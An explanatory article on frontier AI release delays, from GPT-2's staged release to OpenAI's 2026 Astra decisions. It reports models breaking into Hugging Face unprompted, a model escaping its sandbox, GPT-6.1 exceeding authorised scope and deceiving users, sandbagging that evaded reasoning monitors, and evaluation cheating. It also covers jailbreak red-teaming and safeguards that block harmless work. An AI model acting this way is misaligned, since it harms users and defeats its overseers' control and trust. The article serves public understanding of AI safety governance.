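# Delays to frontier AI product releases over safety and copyright concerns

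## What a release delay is and how the practice began

A release delay is an AI developer's decision to postpone, restrict or cancel a product because of the possible consequences of offering it. Most of the well-known cases involve frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. A developer can also sell access to a model while keeping the weights to itself, and many arguments about release concern the difference between selling access and releasing the weights.

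Developers delay products for many reasons, but three have caused most of the argument. Tests may show that a model could help someone do serious harm, or that it acts in ways its developer did not intend. A model may reproduce copyrighted books, songs or pictures from its training data. Or a product may cause public controversy, with objections from users, artists or a government. These reasons often overlap, since a copyright complaint from a famous author is also a public controversy.

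### From training to general availability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff) and external deployment. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. External deployment often begins with a limited preview for a small group of approved users, followed by general availability, when any customer can use the product.

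While a model is still in training, the developer's management decides whether to stop. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, in OpenAI's view, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company treats that as a goal, so the check is still being developed.

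The rules for testing are firmer. OpenAI set them out in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). A safety framework like this one is a developer's written rules linking what a model can do to the protections it needs. Before deployment, OpenAI's staff test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether people might lose control of it. They then assess the safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm, either in the model (training it to refuse certain requests) or around it (a separate program that blocks them). If too much risk remains, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

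A developer can also pause access to a model after people have started using it. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described giving some of its staff a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

At OpenAI, a body outside management can also halt a release. This is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, highlighted court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions and requests for data had delayed a model on many other occasions. The group found no public sign that the committee,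 whose members are all part-time, has any staff of its own. Staffing matters because the committee has to learn of a problem in time to stop a release.

When a model reaches general availability, the developer normally publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer can still withdraw a product that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back open weights, because anyone may have copied them. Developers also do not always control the timing of a release. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

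### The forms a delay takes

A developer that decides to hold something back has a choice of ways to do it:

- It can set a later date. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was pausing parts of its work on Astra, then its next model, but would eventually release it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.
- It can admit fewer users. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at hacking, to cyber defenders first, a restraint that Bau (2026) praised in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*.
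- It can leave out a feature or a country. Google opened its Bard chatbot to some 180 countries in May 2023 but not to the European Union, which had to wait until July.
- It can pause training. OpenAI did so in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.
- It can cancel. The Otago Daily Times reported in late September 2026, in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, that OpenAI had done that too.

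One decision can fall into two of these categories, as OpenAI's August pause did by stopping some training and delaying Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two developments as background: its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and preliminary evidence indicated that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own rules. Axios thought this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Whether it was the first depends on whether restricting a finished model counts, since Anthropic had done that over a model's hacking ability four months earlier, while Astra was still in development when OpenAI slowed it.

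In a release delay, the developer could ship a product or continue a training run, and would do so if not for a concern about safety or copyright. This differs from ordinary lateness, in which the software has bugs, the company has too few chips to serve it, or the marketing team wants a better week to launch.

Only the developer knows what it would otherwise have done. Outsiders may not notice a delay if the company never announced a date, and a delay may have several causes at once. Siddiqui (2026) gave an example in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. Around the same time, the company stopped taking new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra, which was already on the market, had strained its computing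 capacity. If the next product had come out a month late, safety concerns, limited capacity or both could have been the reason. According to Kolter's testimony, the committee's queries delayed models on many occasions. The public still does not know which models or why, so some safety delays have presumably been mistaken for ordinary ones.

### GPT-2, 2019

In 2019, OpenAI's decision to withhold a language model was news in itself, but between July and September 2026 the company disclosed a halted staff trial, a pause in training and a cancelled release. This section still begins with the 2019 case because OpenAI publicly explained each step and the outcome is known.

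OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in prose that felt close to human, though getting a good result took several tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in its training data, but it could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes made basic mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

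OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI was predicting these harms and did not report any test of whether GPT-2 made them easier. The cases of 2026 differ most in that developers could point to break-ins that had already happened.

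OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to revisit the subject in six months.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, in which it released a family of models gradually and paused after each one to see what people did with it. It also shared the larger versions privately with research partners.

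| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | The full model is too open to misuse to release |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Riskier than the small version, but many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2; the full model may follow in a few months |
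| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts use those figures. The November date comes from The Next Web, in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).)

Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it, and Google lent him specialised chips for free. In June he announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He withheld them after a public argument. By then his copy had turned out to be weaker than even the small model OpenAI had released in February.

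In August a team at Brown University trained its own version of the full-size GPT-2 and published the weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done the work, at an estimated cost of $50,000 in cloud computing. The model came close to the original on most standard measures of how well a model predicts text. The team argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to copy, and that this one was not. They also thought that defenders needed the model, because large language models were the best available tool for detecting text written by such models.

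So the general public had no access to the full-size model for about six months, and OpenAI withheld its own version for about ten more weeks. By November, other developers had released even larger models. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By that account, the last part of the delay served to finish the experiment, and it cannot have kept much from anyone with the skill to use the Brown version.

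The nine months produced information about how credible readers found GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported in August that, in a study by Cornell University researchers, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a real disinformation campaign would work. In a later Cornell survey, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small increase between the last two as one reason it felt readier to release the full model.

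A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacism and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would need to catch about 99.9% or more to work.

OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so. It added that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding is limited evidence about the risk of the full model, because only the smaller versions were public for most of the period. It is equally consistent with the model never having been very dangerous and with the delay having worked.

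Outsiders disagreed about the staged release. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body that included OpenAI, called it a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, said it had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed copying. Others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the staged release had done little good in this case because the work was so easy to repeat, but that it might set a precedent.

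Some developers had already followed OpenAI's example by the time she spoke. OpenAI reported in its August account that in May the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had held back the large versions of Grover, a similar model, and Hugging Face had decided not to release the large version of GPT-2. The protection was always going to be temporary, and Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20.

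## Deciding whether dangerous capabilities should hold a release

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it had no rule for turning test results into a release decision. Large developers now write such rules in advance, in their safety frameworks. A framework lists the kinds of harm the developer is watching for and sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger protections. The developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but must hold it until it judges the matching safeguards good enough.

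### What a threshold requires

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The next version kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, describes the removal of the lower levels as a loss because they had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. It interprets Critical to mean that the developer should stop training the model.

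OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is more permissive than the earlier rule because it lets the company continue developing a Critical model if safeguards reduce the risk enough during development. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the difference between the two levels in general terms. The specific definitions below also appear as the upper two tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law.

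| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | Could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Could open new routes to severe harm |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or carries out the whole process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
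| When safeguards must be ready | Before deployment | During development as well |

The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI describes most of its work on these as exploratory. The framework counts a harm as severe if, for example, a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

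### How tests become a rating

Testers cannot safely find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so they test related abilities instead. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, which people mostly learn by doing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests related to that skill, each with a threshold based on human experts' performance. Astra refused many of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to decline risky biology requests. Since refusals don't show what a model knows, OpenAI calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a right answer.

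| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the thresholds on the unadjusted scores and three on the adjusted ones. OpenAI used the adjusted scores and rated the model High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It added that studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

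A model would have to help an expert design something new to reach Critical in biology. OpenAI tested for this by asking Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished so that the answers would not be in its training data. Astra fell short on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

The cut-offs for those tests are rough. OpenAI said three of them were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to set them. It also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model had guessed how many right answers each question had from a label in the test software. OpenAI says the final rating is a judgement based on all the evidence, and that it treats test scores as a lower bound on what a model can do.

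### The equivalent step at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit it to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on. It still limited Claude Mythos Preview to cyber defenders in April, and in June it released a safer version, which one of its product heads described as "deliberately more conservative". OpenAI's rule for Critical models still applies during development, as Anthropic's commitment to pause once did.

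Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses what the company calls critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, which the company reviews before an external launch. It also reviews safety cases for some large internal deployments.

### Astra: from suspicion to a rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, on 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it was testing. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI did not say that Astra had met the definition of Critical, and it was still running tests.

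The suspicion was enough to trigger the rules for a Critical model. OpenAI had also treated earlier models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and monitored all of its work as an agent (work in which a model uses tools to carry out a task). It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. On 18 August a significant number of these jobs were still waiting. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it now required for its strongest models added about 20% to the computing cost of running them. (A two-week pause in training had a different cause, the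 break-in at Hugging Face.)

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

OpenAI used automated tests and trials run by its own experts. One automated test, ExploitBench, requires a model to turn known flaws in part of a web browser into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected the score was too high because Astra had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

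The experts' trials match the definition of Critical more closely, because they required Astra to find unknown flaws in well-protected software without help. The experts gave it a goal, the software's source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke through a widely used browser's defences in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

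The security company Irregular also tested the model for OpenAI and reported a more mixed result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Difficulty of Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

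Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place, but it concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

These results leave some doubt about whether Astra met the definition as written. The first of the two ways to reach Critical involves "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI described its experts' success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular may also have used a higher standard for what counts as hardened. OpenAI could have read the definition narrowly and argued for another High rating, which would have required less of it. Its choice of the stricter rating is some evidence that it did not bend the definition to release the model sooner.

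### The safeguards and the release

A Critical rating in cybersecurity required OpenAI to guard against both people using Astra for attacks and Astra launching attacks that nobody had asked for.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI also set Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky.

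OpenAI also added misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block harmful requests or answers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology. If it does, a slower one analyzes the answer and can block it. Another classifier monitors the model's internal activity for signs that a harmful answer is coming and can pause the output during a further check.

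OpenAI then tried to break these defences. Its automated attacks used at least 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. OpenAI took measures against these jailbreaks and kept testing. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks, but none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

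OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the "cannot rule out" announcement and two days after the Critical rating. OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but it had given no earlier launch date, so outsiders cannot calculate how many days the release was delayed.

Ordinary customers received a model with much of its hacking ability blocked. A small group of testers had access to more of it at first, and OpenAI planned to extend this to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The system card gives a sense of the difference:

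| Type of task | Astra with ordinary access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced requests, because OpenAI kept blocking work outside the programme's purpose.

OpenAI warned that its safeguards would also sometimes slow or stop harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product, might be able to review an interrupted task and continue, but a task running through a customer's own software would stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the limits would hinder some agencies and businesses trying to fix flaws before attackers found them.

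### The UK institute's test

Three months after the release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided further evidence on the rating. It had asked models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built and the hardest it has used so far. Test networks often contain a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this one did not, so the models had to find their own way in.

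GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

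The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup mistake gave them a head start, and no security team was defending the network. Defenders might have stopped some of the attacks. The mistake also makes it harder to say how difficult the network was. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, though, the head start alone was not enough to get in.

AISI concluded that cyber capability had advanced rapidly since April. This result is also evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating. It mainly supports the second way to reach Critical, which is carrying out a new attack from start to finish with only a general goal, while OpenAI's trials on a browser and an operating system mainly addressed the first. Together, the AISI result and OpenAI's trials make the rating considerably better supported than it was in September.

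The result cannot show whether OpenAI was right to release the model, because that decision depended on how well the safeguards would work, and AISI had turned them off. Testing without safeguards is appropriate for a capability rating, which concerns what a model can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result as a warning and said that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

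### Two ways for a threshold to fail

A developer that relies on a threshold can hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one. Lowering the threshold makes a dangerous release less likely but causes more needless delays.

The right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a developer thinks a model has probability *p* of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do harm *H*, and holding a harmless one would cause a loss *C*. The expected harm from releasing is *pH*, and the expected loss from holding is (1 − *p*)*C*, so holding is better when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If the harm would be a hundred times the loss from a needless delay, the developer should hold the model if it thinks the chance of danger is above about 1%. Nobody can estimate these quantities well for a real model, but the calculation shows why a developer might reasonably act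 on a suspicion.

A needless delay would have harmed users as well as the developer. Defenders would have waited longer for a tool that finds flaws, and people with no interest in hacking would have gone without a better model for everything else.

Faults in testing can make a model's rating too high or too low. Astra's memory of published flaws probably raised its ExploitBench score. Cheating can also inflate scores, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI also found that models show more ability when testers let them use more computing power than usual, so an attacker with a large budget might get more out of a model than the developer's testers did.

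A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a program that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect an Astra model that was secretly sandbagging.

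Astra was following instructions in that experiment, so the result is not evidence that it held back in the tests for its rating. The finding still matters more for biology than for cybersecurity. Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity because it succeeded at difficult tasks, and sandbagging cannot produce a success. It was not rated Critical in biology because it scored below the cut-offs, and a model could in principle score low because it lacks an ability or because it is hiding it. OpenAI also ran three of the four biology tests on a version without the usual refusals, and the scores were still below the cut-offs. This makes refusals an unlikely explanation for the low scores but does not rule out sandbagging.

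### Who has to prove what

Under a rule like OpenAI's, a developer must act whenever it cannot rule out a danger, so it has to either show that its model lacks the dangerous capability or treat the model as though it had it. Without such a rule, the developer can carry on until someone shows that the model is dangerous. In Astra's case, waiting for proof would have meant another 25 days of training and testing under weaker controls, on a model that OpenAI then rated Critical.

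Showing that a model lacks an ability gets harder as models improve. AISI published a template in 2024 for arguing that a system cannot carry out cyberattacks. Such an argument needs tests that the model fails, so a test on which every new model scores 100% cannot support it. OpenAI has retired several older cyber tests because models had become too good at them.

The shift in the burden of proof applies only to the rating. Once OpenAI treats a model as Critical, it has to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework does not define that phrase numerically. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post about the 2025 version, argued that the document was not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025)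 went further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

OpenAI's handling of Astra addresses part of this criticism. The company slowed its work, spent heavily on safeguards and restricted what most customers could do. But it chose and judged the safeguards itself and published only a summary of its internal report on them, leaving out details that might help attackers. The system card shows that Astra refuses more often than earlier models, but not how much risk remained or how much would have been unacceptable.

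Outside testers have had trouble filling this gap. In April 2026 AISI examined the safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, and needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but AISI could not properly test the final version to confirm this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

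OpenAI has since begun to give outside researchers closer access. In November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They started more than two months after Astra went on sale.

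## Deciding whether a model's own conduct should hold a release

A capability rating describes what a model can do, especially for someone who wants to do harm. The developer must also decide whether the model behaves acceptably for people who mean no harm. The model might claim to have finished a job that it hasn't, or use an account without permission. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and call tests of its conduct alignment tests.

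Filters on users' requests do little to solve this problem, because the request can be harmless. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a database and it deletes records it had no permission to touch. A misuse classifier would have had no reason to block the request. Selling only to approved customers also does little, because they would get the same model.

A developer can monitor the model's actions instead. OpenAI's classifiers check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop work that looks unauthorized. But the company treats them as a second layer of defence and says they cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable. The release of a model that fails its alignment tests may therefore have to wait, even if every classifier works.

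### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, AFP reported in *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Some outlets called the decision a delay.

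Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorized, and GPT-6.1 was more likely to go ahead without permission. In the other, which tested whether the model accurately reported what it had done, GPT-6.1 was more likely to deceive people about its actions.

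An unauthorized action is worse when the model also misreports it. A user who gets an honest report can try to undo the action or take away the model's access. After a false report, the user may not find out until the damage appears somewhere else.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorized behavior. For example, a persistent agent that cannot open a folder it needs may look for another way to do the job, which is useful if the other way is permitted but a problem if it involves a colleague's account.

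Jain called the bar "extremely high". OpenAI published neither GPT-6.1's scores on the two evaluations nor the scores it needed to pass. It had published some results for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September. These may not come from the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, but they give an idea of how OpenAI measures conduct.

One test begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked one of the model's actions. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it attempts something similar or tries to get around the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer in this test.

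Another test uses the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that OpenAI's models were working on when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the figures don't show how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

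OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so its successor, GPT-6.1, could have done worse than Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described GPT-6.1 as more prone to deception than "previous models", which might include Sol. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a slight decline or a serious failure without seeing the scores.

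A developer could refuse to release any model that behaves worse than its last one. This rule needs no agreed scale for honesty, but it ties the standard to the model already on sale, so a company whose current model behaves badly could release one that is only slightly better. Jain's mention of a bar suggests that OpenAI also has some fixed standard in mind.

Customers still had GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models that OpenAI had launched the week before. The company later released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that AISI tested on its simulated network. OpenAI planned to investigate GPT-6.1's failures and use the same base model for further research, according to Davis (2026), a blogger summarizing the Wall Street Journal's report.

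Holding back GPT-6.1 deprived customers only of its improvements over GPT-6 Astra, which was available, so even a modest chance of serious harm would have justified waiting. A developer with nothing comparable on sale would have lost more by waiting.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 during its second training pause in about two months. A pause mainly delays products still in development. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

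| | Pause announced on 18 August | Pause from 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | A research model's unauthorized connection to the internet |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
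| What OpenAI wanted before resuming | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | An explanation of the failure and additional safeguards |

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of their hacking ability, and nobody had told them to target that company. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

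The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave OpenAI time to strengthen its research systems, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training infrastructure. Both the break-in and the findings about Astra clearly played a part, and it is hard to say how long OpenAI would have paused for either one alone.

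OpenAI also changed its monitoring rules. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and staff must pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It had said it would first use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. When it announced the restart, it said the new safety and security requirements were in place but did not explain which evidence of alignment had persuaded it, so outsiders cannot check whether the company met the condition it had set.

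The September pause followed a second containment failure. On 20 September a research model sent questions to an outside chatbot from a training environment that should have prevented it. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the kill switch had failed.

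This incident looks much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI stopped more of its work. One plausible reason is that the first round of improvements had not been enough. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

OpenAI investigated the cause and added barriers in two independent layers before it resumed. It has since moved frontier training offline and built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the company also had its strongest models attack the new defences, and that they found further weaknesses.

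The pause may also have made it harder to fix GPT-6.1 in time for an October launch. OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, which would have left little time to retrain the model and repeat the tests. This is a guess based on the dates, but OpenAI gave the test results as its reason.

Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also noted that every major lab had recently reported cyber incidents, which is a reason to ask Anthropic for evidence, though it doesn't disprove the company's claim.

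### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI uses different safeguards at different stages of a model's lifecycle. During research, it assumes it cannot yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

Letting staff use a model is a big step because the model leaves its isolated environment. It can then reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. A badly behaved model could therefore damage OpenAI's systems before any customer sees it.

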